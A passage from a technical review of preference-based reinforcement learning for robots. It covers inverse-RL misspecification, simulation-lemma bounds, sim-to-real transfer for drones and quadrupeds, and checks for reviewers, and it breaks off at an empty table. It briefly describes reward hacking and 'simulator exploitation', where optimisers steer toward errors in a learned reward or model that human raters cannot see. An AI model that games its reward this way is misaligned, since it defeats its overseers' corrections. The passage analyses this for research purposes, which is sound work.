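A wrong model does more damage when the program learns from what people do than when it learns from what they prefer to watch. Suppose a driver with w = 0.75 demonstrates a stop on the wet road, braking at 4 m/s² because the tyres can't do more. If the program's model allows 8 m/s², the program treats 4 m/s² as her preference and infers w = 0.615. It would infer the same weight from a driver with w = 0.95. If the car later uses w = 0.615 on a dry road, it will brake at 4 m/s² although the first driver wants 5.48 m/s².

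Wirth and colleagues explain that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, can treat the demonstrated trajectory as preferred to all others. The dynamics determine which other trajectories are possible. In a comparison, the person sees both options, so the program doesn't have to work out the alternatives.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a tiny error in the assumed dynamics can remove any useful guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. Under the standard assumptions about how people choose actions, including perfect optimality, if there is any error in the dynamics,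 no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be guaranteed.

The proof relies on behaviour revealing only average rewards. Suppose the program assumes that hard braking causes a skid 10 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 11 per cent. One candidate reward gives 0 points to both a clean stop and a skid. Another gives 1,000 points to a clean stop and takes off 9,000 for a skid. At 10 per cent, hard braking is worth 0 points on average under both rewards, so the program can't distinguish between them. At 11 per cent, it is still worth 0 under the first but −100 under the second. Multiplying the second reward's numbers by ten would make the gap ten times larger.

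A person's choice between an animation of a clean stop and an animation of a skid is enough to distinguish the two rewards. She sees which outcome occurred in each, so neither option involves a chance of skidding. The theorem therefore strengthens the case for comparisons, provided the program scores the trajectories she saw rather than averaging over the outcomes the model predicts.

The theorem describes the worst case over a very large set of reward functions. Skalse and Abate note that a smaller set might avoid the problem, although it would have to contain the true reward. The braking example has such a set, with only one unknown weight. If the driver brakes at 5.48 m/s² on a dry road and the model underestimates this by 1 per cent, the inferred weight falls from 0.75 to about 0.746. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate had proved a similar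 result that required the learned reward to have exactly the same best policies as the true one. They added that nearly correct dynamics would presumably lead to similar policies. The 2024 theorem shows that this can't be guaranteed in general, though it may still be true of many practical tasks.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) describes an expert and a learner whose decision problems differ only in their dynamics. The learner tries to spend the same share of its time in each state as the expert, but this may be impossible. For example, an expert driver braking at 5.48 m/s² on a dry road stops in 1.8 seconds, while the learner's car on a wet road needs at least 2.5 seconds. No reward can make the learner match this demonstration, so the best-fitting reward may be distorted.

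There is less evidence on comparisons, and it comes from simulation. Liu and colleagues fitted a model to recorded transitions, generated motions with it and used comparisons of those motions to learn a reward. The resulting behaviour succeeded in a simulated maze even though the model was approximate. This result agrees with the argument above, but the labeller was a program that made no mistakes, so the experiment didn't test what a person can see on a screen.

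### How a small error grows

Planning is different because the prediction itself has to be right. The standard result on how much a wrong model can distort a policy's value is the simulation lemma, which dates from work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual form, for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

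V is a policy's expected total reward in the real world, and V̂ is the total that the model predicts for the same policy. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. ε_R is the largest error in the reward for a single step. ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. If a model moves 1 per cent of the probability from the right states to wrong ones, ε_T is 0.02, because the sum counts that 1 per cent twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

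Take γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second. The highest possible value is then 100. With a perfect reward and ε_T = 0.02, the lemma limits the error to

0.99 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.01²) = 99

A model that is 99 per cent right at every step could therefore, as far as this bound goes, be wrong about nearly everything.

A reward error of 0.01 per step adds only 1 point to the bound. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same comparison in general terms. The effect of dynamics errors grows with the square of the effective horizon, so reward errors are mild by comparison. This helps preference learning only if the reward error is small everywhere. A reward network trained without examples of sliding may be wrong by far more than 0.01 when the car slides.

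The bound of 99 is loose because the proof allows the model to misplace another 1 per cent of the probability at every step without checking how much is left. After enough steps, it has misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, and this leads to a smaller bound:

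|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With the same numbers, the limit falls from 99 to about 50. For a manoeuvre of 50 steps without discounting, the old bound is 12.3 out of 50 and the new one is 10.5, so the improvement matters most over long horizons.

Lobel and Parr also prove that the new bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions. In their two-state example, the real robot stays in the good state forever and collects a reward at every step. In the model, it has a small chance at each step of falling into a bad state, where it stays forever and earns nothing. In most robot tasks, it is easier to recover from an error. A car that drifts a few centimetres off its line can steer back, so the typical error may be much smaller than 50.

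When the program uses the model to choose a policy, the possible loss doubles, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the recommended one, each by as much as the bound. In the 100-step example, this guarantees only that the loss is at most 99.5 out of 100, which is almost useless.

The lemma has another weakness for robotics. Many simulators are deterministic and predict a single next state. If a simulator predicts that the car will be at 3.000 metres and it is really at 3.001, the predicted and true distributions don't overlap. ε_T then takes its maximum value of 2, the same value as if the prediction were off by a kilometre.

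*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) avoids this by measuring how far apart the predicted and real states are. If one step adds an error of at most Δ, and stretches the distance between two nearby states by a factor of at most K, the error after n steps is at most

Δ (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

An error of 1 millimetre per step can add up to at most 50 millimetres after 50 steps if K = 1, about 10 millimetres if K = 0.9, because each step shrinks the earlier errors, and about 1.2 metres if K = 1.1. A controller that corrects deviations can keep K below 1, while a robot that is losing its balance has a K above 1. A model can therefore be accurate enough for one task but not for another, even if its one-step error is the same in both.

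### Why optimisers find the errors

These bounds apply to any policy, but a planner tends to pick policies whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all really worth 10 points, and the model's error on each is random with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring plan will appear to be worth about 13.2 points, but the robot will get 10. If the learned reward adds an independent error of the same size, the apparent value rises to about 14.6. On average, the model and the reward each contribute half of the excess, because a plan is most likely to score highest when both err in its favour. With both errors, searching a million plans instead of a thousand raises the apparent value to about 16.9, but the robot still gets 10.

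Errors in the model and errors in the learned reward often occur on the same motions. Engineers check a simulator on ordinary motions, and people mostly compare ordinary motions, so both the model and the reward have to extrapolate when a planner tries an extreme one.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, combine the two errors in one bound:

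|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × average of [ reward error + γ R_max / (2(1 − γ)) × transition error ]

R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. This bound averages the model's errors over the states and actions that the policy visits, whereas the simulation lemma uses the largest error anywhere. Large errors in places the robot never goes therefore don't affect the result. But an optimiser can raise the average error by choosing a policy that takes the robot where the model is wrong.

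Suppose γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, and the model is perfect except in one region, where the reward error is 0.5 and the transition error is 0.2. Each visit to that region contributes 0.5 + 49.5 × 0.2 = 10.4 to the average. A policy that spends 1 per cent of its time there has a bound of 10.4 out of 100. If further training raises that share to 5 per cent because the predicted scores there are high, the bound rises to 52 even though the model hasn't changed.

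Dann and colleagues call this simulator exploitation, and treat it as the same problem as reward hacking, in which a policy finds errors in a learned reward. In both cases an optimiser works on an imperfect substitute for what people care about. The comparison is useful, but people can correct errors in the reward much more easily than errors in the dynamics. Liu and colleagues show the person motions from successive rounds of planning, so that she can quickly correct a reward that leads to bad behaviour. She can't correct the dynamics this way, because the model generates the motions she sees. If the planner finds an impossibly short stop, she sees a short stop and may well approve of it. She might notice a hand passing through a table, but a car that brakes at 5.48 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² looks normal.

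To find out how much exploitation matters, Dann and colleagues ran each learning method for a million steps on four control tasks and kept the simulator it had learned. They then trained a new policy entirely inside that simulator and tested it in the original environment. With simulators learned in the conventional way, the new policy failed to swing up a pole on a cart, swing up a pendulum or reach with an arm, and succeeded only at balancing a pole that was already upright.

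Their own method deliberately collected data where the simulator was most wrong, and the policies trained in the resulting simulators were close to optimal on all four tasks. The two methods also fitted their simulators differently, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the data. The "real" environments were also simulations, so the experiment demonstrates exploitation cleanly but doesn't test how well a physics simulator matches a robot.

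### Where simulators are accurate

Dann and colleagues distinguish several meanings of accuracy. The strictest requires whole trajectories to match, so that an observer couldn't tell the simulator from reality. A weaker one requires every policy to earn the same total reward in both. A simulator that leaves out the static on a television in the room meets only the weaker requirement, because the static doesn't affect the task. Matching only the best achievable total reward is too weak, since completely different behaviour might earn that reward in the simulator.

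The second meaning, though appealing for robotics, is hard to apply when learning from preferences. Judging which inaccuracies are harmless requires knowing the reward, which the program is using the simulator to learn. For example, a team may leave tyre noise out of the simulator as irrelevant, and then discover that the passenger cares about it more than about stopping distance.

Some kinds of motion are harder to predict than others, whatever the reward. In another experiment, Dann and colleagues fitted models to five simulated machines and compared the average error with the error in sensitive regions, such as ground contact, joint limits and sudden changes in drag. With conventional fitting, the error for a pendulum was 0.055 on average and 0.178 in the sensitive regions. The errors were 0.100 and 0.140 for a one-legged hopping robot, and almost equal for a simulated cheetah, at 0.232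 and 0.235. The gaps are partly due to the experiment's design, because the training data deliberately included few examples from the sensitive regions. But real data often have the same bias, because a robot that works properly rarely hits its joint limits.

**Flight.** A drone in open air is close to the ideal case because it is a rigid body whose motion depends mainly on its mass, shape, rotor thrust and drag. If the model overestimates thrust by 2 per cent, a hovering drone that receives no correction sinks about 10 centimetres in the first second. The error grows smoothly, and the controller can measure it and add thrust. Predictions are less reliable near the ground or a wall, where the drone flies through air disturbed by its own rotors.

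**Walking and running.** A small error in the coefficient of friction can change whether a foot holds or slips. If a leg pushes sideways with 0.55 times the force that presses it down, the foot holds at a coefficient of 0.6 and slips at 0.5. Any error in the robot's lean then grows as it tips. A robot with its weight half a metre above the ground falls roughly like an upside-down pendulum, and without correction a small lean doubles about every 0.16 seconds. At 50 time steps per second, this gives a K of about 1.09, close to the bad case above. A simulator can therefore rarely predict exactly where a running robot will be in five seconds. It may still be good enough to train a policy that keeps correcting its balance, because such a policy doesn't depend on a long prediction.

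**Grasping.** Errors have less time to build up in a grasp, but it often either holds or fails completely. To hold a half-kilogram object between two fingers, each finger has to press with 4.9 newtons if the coefficient of friction is 0.5, and with 6.1 newtons if it is 0.4. A policy that learns to press with 5.5 newtons in a simulator with a coefficient of 0.5 will drop the object if the real coefficient is 0.4. Squeezing harder gives a margin for error with a tin but can bruise a ripe peach. Friction, weight and stiffness also vary between objects, so a simulator that is accurate for one tin may be inaccurate for the next object.

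**Cloth and other soft objects** are probably the hardest of the four. A few numbers describe the position of a rigid box, but a towel can bend at every point, and its folds rub against one another. Even a perfect simulator would need the towel's starting shape, and a camera can't see the layers underneath. Two towels with the same visible outline can fall differently when the robot lifts a corner. A planner that relies on the simulation may fail to make the fold at all, but a person watching the same animation can still say whether she wants her towels folded in halves or in thirds.

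## Moving a preference-trained policy from simulator to robot

A policy may satisfy everyone who watches it in a simulator and still fail on the robot, because the two differ in friction, thrust, motor delay and much else. A team can prepare for this in six steps:

1. Measure the robot's physical parameters.
2. Correct the simulator with recordings of the robot's motion.
3. Vary whatever is still uncertain during training.
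4. Train the reward and the policy on comparisons.
5. Test the policy in simulated conditions that it didn't meet in training.
6. Run it on the robot, with limits on speed and force at first.

Among the preference-based studies that ran policies on real robots, one drone study relied mainly on an accurate model, while two studies of four-legged robots relied more on random variation.

### Measuring the robot and correcting the simulator

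Engineers call the first step system identification. In the wet-road example, the car could brake at 8 m/s² in the model, but the real tyres could manage only 4. One emergency stop from 10 m/s would have exposed the error, because the car would have needed 12.5 metres instead of 6.25. The team could then have calculated the real limit as v²/2d = 100/25 = 4 m/s². The test is easy to run, but the result holds only for that road in that weather.

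Some parameters are harder to measure because different combinations produce the same motion. A hovering drone's thrust equals its weight, whether the drone is heavy with strong rotors or light with weak ones, so the team has to weigh it to tell the two cases apart. Hovering also provides almost no information about motor delay because the rotor speeds barely change, so measuring the delay requires a test with sudden commands.

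Even with the right parameters, the equations leave things out. The second step is to record the robot in motion and subtract the model's prediction from the measurement:

Δ(x, u) = measured acceleration − predicted acceleration

The team fits a function of state x and action u to these differences, then adds it to the simulator. The correction is reliable only near the recorded motions. This is a problem for acrobatics because recordings of gentle flight contain little data on upside-down flight, and collecting more requires someone to fly the drone upside down.

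The work also has to be repeated for each new robot. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (Scaramuzza and Kaufmann, 2023) describes two ways to move a policy to a new task, sensor or machine. One is to retrain it in simulation, which requires identifying the sensors and dynamics again. The other is to adapt it with learned corrections, which avoids this step but works only if the task stays the same. That limit matters for preference learning because a person who has taught a drone one manoeuvre may ask for a very different one next.

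### Randomising what stays uncertain

Domain randomisation draws the uncertain parameters afresh for each practice run. Training then looks for the policy that does best on average over all the draws:

maximise over π: E[ R(trajectory of policy π in a simulator with parameters ξ) ]

Here ξ might contain the floor's friction, the robot's mass and the amount of sensor noise, and E is the average over the chosen ranges.

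Wide ranges are more likely to include the real robot, but they also make the policy more cautious. Suppose the car's braking limit could be anywhere between 4 and 8 m/s², the car can't sense the limit in advance, and the penalty for a collision is large. The car has to brake as if every road were wet, so on a dry road a passenger may get a gentler stop than she wants, as she did with the overcautious model in the previous section.

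Randomisation can greatly reduce the need for real-world data. Scaramuzza and Kaufmann describe a drone-racing system that needed a large amount of this data to learn to find the gates, and more whenever the gates' appearance changed substantially. Their team later trained the vision network entirely in simulation, with random lighting, gate shapes, floor textures and backgrounds, and it worked on the real drone without further training. Variation in friction or thrust is harder for the policy to handle than these visual changes, because it changes which actions work.

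### How randomisation affects the comparisons

In preference learning, the simulator used to train the policy usually also generates the motions that people judge. If the two clips in a pair use different random draws of the simulator's settings, such as road grip, the person may end up comparing road conditions rather than driving. A policy that tries to brake at 5.48 m/s² stops in 9.1 metres on one draw and 12.5 metres on another. A program can still learn the person's reward from the answer, unless the person makes allowances for a visible skid. A team can avoid this problem by using the same draw for both clips.

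Drawing different simulator parameters for the two trajectories does more harm when the program treats an answer as a comparison between policies. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) defines a preference between two policies through one trajectory from each. In a method like this, the better policy could lose the comparison because its trajectory was simulated with low friction.

Randomisation can also remove the motions a person would have liked best. A robot that might slip at any moment may learn to take short, flat steps, so the person never sees a livelier gait. The team could collect the comparisons without randomisation and add it only for the final training, but the final policy will then stumble and recover in ways that nobody has judged, so the reward network has to extrapolate.

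For the policy they put on a real robot, Kadokawa and colleagues randomised the sensor noise and physical parameters, but not the features that the reward model receives, such as body height and step timing. The policy therefore received noisy measurements, while the reward model received exact ones. They treat these features as available only in simulation, so using the reward model to score the robot's real gait would require measuring them first.

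### Testing before and during the first runs

A team that trained with friction coefficients between 0.4 and 0.8 can test the policy at 0.3 and 0.9. If performance drops sharply at either value, a small error in measuring friction could be enough to make the real robot fall. This test needs only computing time, but it can't reveal effects that the simulator leaves out. A second simulator that handles contact differently may reveal some of them.

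Speed limits make the first hardware runs safer, but some motions cannot be slowed down. At the top of a loop, a drone is upside down and its rotors push it towards the ground. To follow a circle with a radius of 1 metre, it needs a speed of at least 3.1 m/s at that point, or gravity alone will pull it inside the circle. The first real loop therefore has to be close to full speed.

### Teaching a drone to fly loops

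Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, taught a drone to fly continuous vertical loops, known as powerloops. Their simulator calculates the drone's motion from these equations:

acceleration = (1/m) × rotated(f_prop + f_aero) + g

angular acceleration = J⁻¹(τ_prop + τ_aero − ω × Jω)

change in rotor speed = (Ω_commanded − Ω) / k

The forces f and torques τ come from the propellers and the surrounding air, and "rotated" means they turn with the drone. The drone's mass is m, J describes how hard it is to rotate, ω is its rate of rotation, and g is gravity. The last equation describes motor delay. If k were 30 milliseconds, a rotor would complete only about half of a commanded speed change in the 20 milliseconds between commands, so a simulator without this delay would let the drone react too quickly.

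In the basic model, thrust grows with the square of rotor speed. Merk and colleagues added data-driven corrections, following earlier research on drone racing. They chose this combination because it is accurate but still fast enough for reinforcement learning, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*. Speed mattered because training took 30 million steps, or about 167 hours of flight at 50 steps per second.

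Their method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), uses five small networks that each score every step. The mean of the five scores is the estimated reward, and their standard deviation shows how much the networks disagree. REC replaces the Bradley–Terry model with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where μ is a clip's total mean score, σ² is the sum of the squared standard deviations over its steps, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Clips last 1.25 seconds, or about 62 steps. Suppose A scores half a point more than B. If the standard deviation is 0.05 at each step, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 0.82. If it is 0.2, the probability falls to 0.59. The Bradley–Terry model would give 0.62 in both cases.

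The sum treats errors at different steps as independent, which probably makes the model overconfident. A network that overrates one moment of a flip is likely to overrate the next one too. With a standard deviation of 0.05 at each step, σ for the clip is 0.39 if the errors are independent and 3.1 if the error is the same at every step.

The formula also fails if all five networks agree, because every predicted preference then becomes 0 or 1. Merk and colleagues therefore added a loss term that keeps the average disagreement near 0.05. Before each retraining, they also reset the network that did worst on the newest answers. They gave the policy a random bonus wherever the networks disagreed, to encourage it to try motions whose reward was uncertain.

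A synthetic labeller first answered 1,000 queries according to a hand-written "shaped" reward. This reward increases with speed around the circle and penalises leaving the circle's plane and changing the commands abruptly. The table shows the best evaluation scores, averaged over three training runs. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training method | Mean score | Standard deviation |
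|---|---|---|
| PPO with the shaped reward itself | 432.4 | 190.8 |
| Standard Preference PPO | 238.9 | 157.5 |
| With the new preference formula | 281.0 | 187.4 |
| With the bonus as well | 153.9 | 174.2 |
| With resetting as well (full REC) | 382.4 | 80.8 |

REC reached 88.4 per cent of the score for the shaped reward, and standard Preference PPO reached 55.2 per cent. The difference is large but uncertain, because it is only about 1.4 times its standard error, with three runs each. Merk and colleagues attribute the large variation to the difficulty of exploring, and report that the drone often failed to get beyond an initial half-flip. They also credit the new formula and the bonus with the largest individual gains. Their drone results don't support this, since the score fell when they added the bonus and rose sharply only when they added resetting.

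### What the human annotator contributed

Next, one person replaced the synthetic labeller and compared clips from the simulator. The annotator saw 1,064 pairs, and the program replaced those marked "I can't tell", leaving 1,000 valid labels. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. In total, the annotator saw about 44 minutes of flight, less than half a per cent of the drone's practice.

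The 88.4 per cent figure measures how well REC recovers a known reward from error-free answers, so it doesn't apply to this policy. With human labels, there was no correct score to compare against, so the annotator chose which version of the policy to deploy.

The annotator often disagreed with the shaped reward. Excluding 76 ties, the annotator chose the clip with the higher shaped reward in 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7 per cent, where chance would give about 50. Merk and colleagues conclude that a hand-written reward misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but the low agreement could have other causes. The program chose many pairs because its reward networks disagreed about them, and those are likely to be close calls. The shaped reward also penalises abrupt commands, which a viewer can't see directly. The annotator may also have been inconsistent, which the study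 could have tested by repeating some questions.

The annotator had also designed the shaped reward. Merk and colleagues argue that this makes the disagreement more convincing, because the annotator knew exactly what the task was meant to be. But it also means the study can't show whether people without that expertise could teach the drone, or whether two annotators would agree, and it leaves independent annotators to future work. The paper's revised title drops the words "Real-World" and "Human", which is fitting because the measured results come mostly from synthetic labels in simulation.

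### What the real flights showed

The real drone weighed 220 grams and could produce 6.5 times the thrust it needed to hover. Merk and colleagues flew four policies on it without further training: one trained on the shaped reward, one trained with standard Preference PPO, and two trained with REC, one using synthetic labels and the other human labels. All four flew continuous loops. They then used the same settings to train a policy for a vertical figure-of-eight from human preferences alone, and the real drone also flew that maneuver.

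The paper describes no domain randomisation, so the transfer seems to have depended on the model and on state feedback. The policy received the drone's position, velocity and orientation during flight, so it could correct small errors in the predicted thrust, and the drone had plenty of spare thrust for these corrections.

The flights are good evidence that a policy trained in this simulator can fly a real drone through a loop, but they don't show which training method is best. Even standard Preference PPO succeeded, though its average score in simulation was little more than half the shaped reward's. For the policies trained with synthetic labels, the team flew the version with the best simulated score, so those flights don't represent an average training run.

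The paper shows long-exposure photographs of the flights, links to a video and says that the manoeuvres succeeded. It reports no hardware measurements, such as tracking error, number of attempts or crash rate, so it is unclear how closely the real loops matched the simulated ones that the annotator preferred.

### Four-legged robots

In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) trained the policy before collecting any preferences. The policy takes five extra numbers as input: the desired speed, the body's pitch, and one number each for trotting, pacing and bounding. They trained it in simulation on random combinations of these numbers. When a user asks for a "happy" walk, a language model proposes several combinations and the user ranks the resulting motions. The program then uses the Bradley–Terry model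 to estimate from the rankings which combination the user wants.

Ranking four motions gives six pairwise comparisons. Clark and colleagues assume that each preference also holds between short segments of the two motions, which gives the program far more pairs to fit. But the extra pairs add no new judgments, and the assumption can fail if a good walk begins with a clumsy step.

With this arrangement, engineers can test the policy on hardware across its range of gaits once, and a new user only changes five inputs. In the drone study, each new manoeuvre required a new policy that might transfer badly. However, users of the gait policy can only choose among behaviours it has already learned.

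Clark and colleagues deployed their policies on Pupper v3, a small four-legged robot. In one of their user studies, 11 people watched videos and preferred the method's motions to those of competing methods about 76 per cent of the time. In another, five people each described two behaviours, such as "playful" or "nervous", and ranked four candidates for each. They preferred the method's final motion in about 77 per cent of comparisons (23 out of 30). Clark and colleagues don't make clear whether the videos showed simulated or real motion, or report how far the two differed.

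Kadokawa and colleagues used ANYmal, another four-legged robot, and a synthetic labeller, so no person's own preferences shaped the gait. Five people took part, but only to calibrate the labeller. They watched simulated videos and chose which of two motions was closer to a reference. When the motions were about equally close, they answered "can't decide" around 60 per cent of the time, and the researchers used these results to decide when the labeller should give that answer.

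After every ten questions, their program trained a new policy from scratch, because policies trained from earlier ones tend to move alike. Each new policy needed about 4.9 million steps, which took 12 or 13 minutes on the computer and would have taken about 27 hours on a real ANYmal. The researchers then ran a crawling gait on the real robot, using the settings they had validated in earlier work, with no extra tuning. The evidence is again images and video, and the researchers don't report whether the real robot kept its body at the intended height of 30 centimetres.

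The comparisons can also come from a language model. In *LAPP*, Jian et al. (2025) used this kind of feedback to control gait patterns and to teach a four-legged robot to backflip. The language model compared numerical records of simulated motion, so it could use quantities that a video doesn't show. The policy also received a hand-written reward. The team varied friction, mass, sensor noise and outside disturbances during training, then ran the policies on a real Unitree Go2, which trotted, bounded, and climbed up and down stairs with steps about 17 centimetres high.

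Policies trained on a hand-written reward, or on one written by a language model, did worse than LAPP on the real stairs, often stumbling and falling. All the policies had trained for the same number of rounds, and LAPP learned to climb stairs faster in simulation, so the others may have fallen because they hadn't finished learning rather than because they transferred badly. The reported hardware tests also didn't include the backflip, for which the team had made the simulated robot lighter during training and restored its weight for testing.

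In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand-written reward with preferences from a language model, which compared simulated motions separately for speed tracking, stability and smoothness. The resulting policies matched or beat ones trained on an expert's reward across four kinds of terrain. The researchers still weighted the three criteria by hand, giving smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles. All the experiments used a simulated Go2, so they don't show whether policies trained without the expert's penalties on joint torque and acceleration would suit real motors.

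### Humanoids and manipulators

Some recent work on walking robots uses "preference" to mean a set of weights on different goals. In *PCHC* (2026), the goals are saving energy and resisting disturbances. An operator can change the weights without retraining the policy, and the team tested how a real Unitree G1 humanoid recovers from a fall. In *PROMO* (2026), the goals are tracking, stability and efficiency on a Go2. Neither robot learned its weights from people's comparisons. The experiments show that one policy can carry several trade-offs from a simulator to a real robot, and a program could estimate such weights from comparisons, much as Clark and colleagues did with their five numbers.

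Merk and colleagues mention earlier research that trained preference models on previous tasks so that a robot arm could adapt to a new one with fewer questions. LAPP also improved three two-handed tasks with simulated hands, including pouring from a kettle, where success rose from 92 to 99 per cent. Grasping can fail completely after a small error in the simulated friction, so results on real hands would be more informative than results on another walking robot.

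The table shows where the judged motion came from in the comparison-based studies.

| Method | Real robot | Who compared | Motion they judged | Hardware result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REC | 220-gram drone | A program, then one person | Simulated | Loops and a figure-of-eight, without measurements |
| Language-guided preference learning | Pupper v3 | A program in tests, people in user studies | Simulated in tests, unclear in user studies | Expressive gaits, no measured reality gap |
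| DAPPER | ANYmal | A program calibrated on five people | Simulated | Crawling gait, shown in images |
| LAPP | Go2 | A language model | Simulated | Trotting, bounding and stairs |

### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer's first request could be to replay some of the judged motions on the robot. The team would place the robot in the same starting state, run the same policy, and measure the deviation over N moments:

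deviation = √( (1/N) Σ ‖x_robot(t) − x_simulator(t)‖² )

Replaying the recorded motor commands without feedback tests the simulator more strictly, but a walking robot would soon fall over. Running the policy with feedback better predicts how the robot will behave. In either case, the team should convert the deviation between simulated and real motion into features, because 10 centimetres may be harmless in one direction and dangerous in another.

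The delivery robot from the first section shows how a deviation can change the result. In the simulator, trajectory A stops 0.9 metres from the person and scores 0.6, while B scores −0.4. If the real robot slides to 0.5 metres in trajectory A, A's score falls to −1.0. Assuming B doesn't change, the predicted probability that she prefers A drops from 73 to 35 per cent, so the real robot should choose B.

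*PROMO* partly supports this check. It measured the real Go2's position and velocity with motion capture and replayed the same recorded trajectory for every setting of the weights, so the settings could be compared. But the weights didn't come from people comparing motions, so replaying clips that people have judged remains a proposal.

A second check is to repeat a sample of the comparisons on the real robot. The same people should also judge the simulated pairs again, because people change some answers even when they see the same pair twice. Suppose a person gives the same answer as before for 90 per cent of the simulated pairs but only 70 per cent of the real ones. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance with 50 pairs of each kind, but it plausibly could be with 20.

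Reviewers should also ask how often the robot failed. Ten successful flights in a row don't rule out a high failure rate, because a policy that crashes on 26 per cent of its flights would still manage this about one time in twenty.

| Check | What it can reveal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the deployed motion with external cameras | Whether the robot does what the team claims | Published: *PROMO* |
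| Run competing policies on the same robot | Whether a gain in simulation survives | Published: the drone flights and LAPP's stairs |
| Compare two sources of answers on the same pairs | Whether a written reward matches a person's choices | Published, in simulation: Merk and colleagues |
| Show motor commands or several viewpoints with each clip | Whether people overlook something that matters on hardware | Merk and colleagues suggest it but didn't test it |
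| Replay judged clips on the robot | Whether people judged motions the robot can make | Proposal, with a partial precedent in *PROMO* |
| Repeat comparisons on real motion | Whether people's choices change | Proposal |
| Use the same random draw for both clips | Whether people are judging the policy or its luck | Proposal |
| Report every attempt, including failures | How reliable the policy is | Proposal, based on ordinary statistics |

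If a team has time for only one of the proposals, repeating comparisons on real motion is probably the most useful, because it tests the robot's movement and the person's view of it together. If her choices change, the replay measurements can help explain why. A large deviation between the real and simulated motions suggests that the simulator is the cause. If they match closely, she is more likely to be reacting to something the animation left out, such as noise.

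## Learning preferences without an accurate model

A team without an accurate model of its robot can still learn what people want. It can fit a model to recordings of the robot's motion, though the model will be only as good as the recordings. It can also learn from existing data, if they resemble the new task. Or it can ask people to judge the real robot. People will judge only a limited number of motions, so this option works best when a few adjustable numbers determine the robot's behaviour.

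### Fitting a model to the robot's motion

Liu and colleagues designed MoP-RL (model-based preference-based reinforcement learning) for robots whose dynamics nobody has written down. It has five stages, and the last two repeat:

1. The robot moves about without a task, and the program records each state, action and next state.
2. A neural network learns to predict the next state from these recordings.
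3. If someone has provided a few demonstrations, the program uses them to give the reward network a head start.
4. The robot plans by trying out action sequences in the learned model.
5. A person compares pairs of trajectories from the planning, and the program refits the reward.

Random actions were enough for the first stage in the simplest test, a two-dimensional maze. In harder tasks, random actions may never reach the interesting states, so the robot received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar ones. The bonus is the error of a network trained to copy the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and never change. This error is low in states the robot has visited often and high elsewhere.

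The dynamics network predicts the change in state rather than the next state itself:

s(t+1) ≈ s(t) + g(s(t), a(t))

Here g is the network's output. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a small penalty on large weights. Predicting the change in state makes sense because the state barely changes from one step to the next. At 20 steps per second, a delivery robot driving at 0.5 m/s advances 2.5 centimetres per step, so a network that predicted the next state directly could look accurate by copying the current position.

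To get ranked pairs before anyone answers a question, the program trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and runs it inside the learned model, replacing some of its actions with random ones. It ranks runs with more random actions lower, on the assumption that they are worse. A couple of demonstrations can therefore produce many ranked pairs, and the robot doesn't have to perform the bad runs.

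The planner uses the cross-entropy method. It draws many action sequences from a normal distribution, predicts where each one leads, and scores the predictions with the current reward. It then fits a new distribution to the best few sequences and repeats.

In the braking example, suppose the passenger's weight is 0.75 and the planner first tries decelerations of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 m/s². The three with the lowest cost are 5, 7 and 4. Their mean is 5.3 and their standard deviation is about 1.2, so the next round's candidates are concentrated near the true optimum of 5.48. After a few more rounds, nearly all the candidates are close to it.

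The candidates from the final round of planning are too similar to make good questions. MoP-RL therefore saves trajectories from every round, including some that scored badly, and picks the pairs with the highest expected information gain. The planner has to generate these trajectories anyway, so the robot can ask varied questions without any extra motion.

The robot carries out only the first action of its plan, then measures its new state and plans again. This keeps model errors from building up beyond the planning horizon. But the bonus favors plans that reach unfamiliar states, where the learned model is least reliable. The published algorithm updates the reward and the bonus as the robot works but doesn't refit the dynamics network, so gaps in the first recordings remain.

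### What MoP-RL saves, and what it costs

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, the model-free algorithm that explores first and reuses old experience. Both methods received the same number of answers on each task: 60 for the maze with coordinates, 1,000 for the maze with images, and 80 for scratching an itch on a person's arm. In the table, "initial rollouts" are those MoP-RL used to fit its dynamics model and those PEBBLE used to explore.

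| Task and method | Initial rollouts | Training rollouts | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
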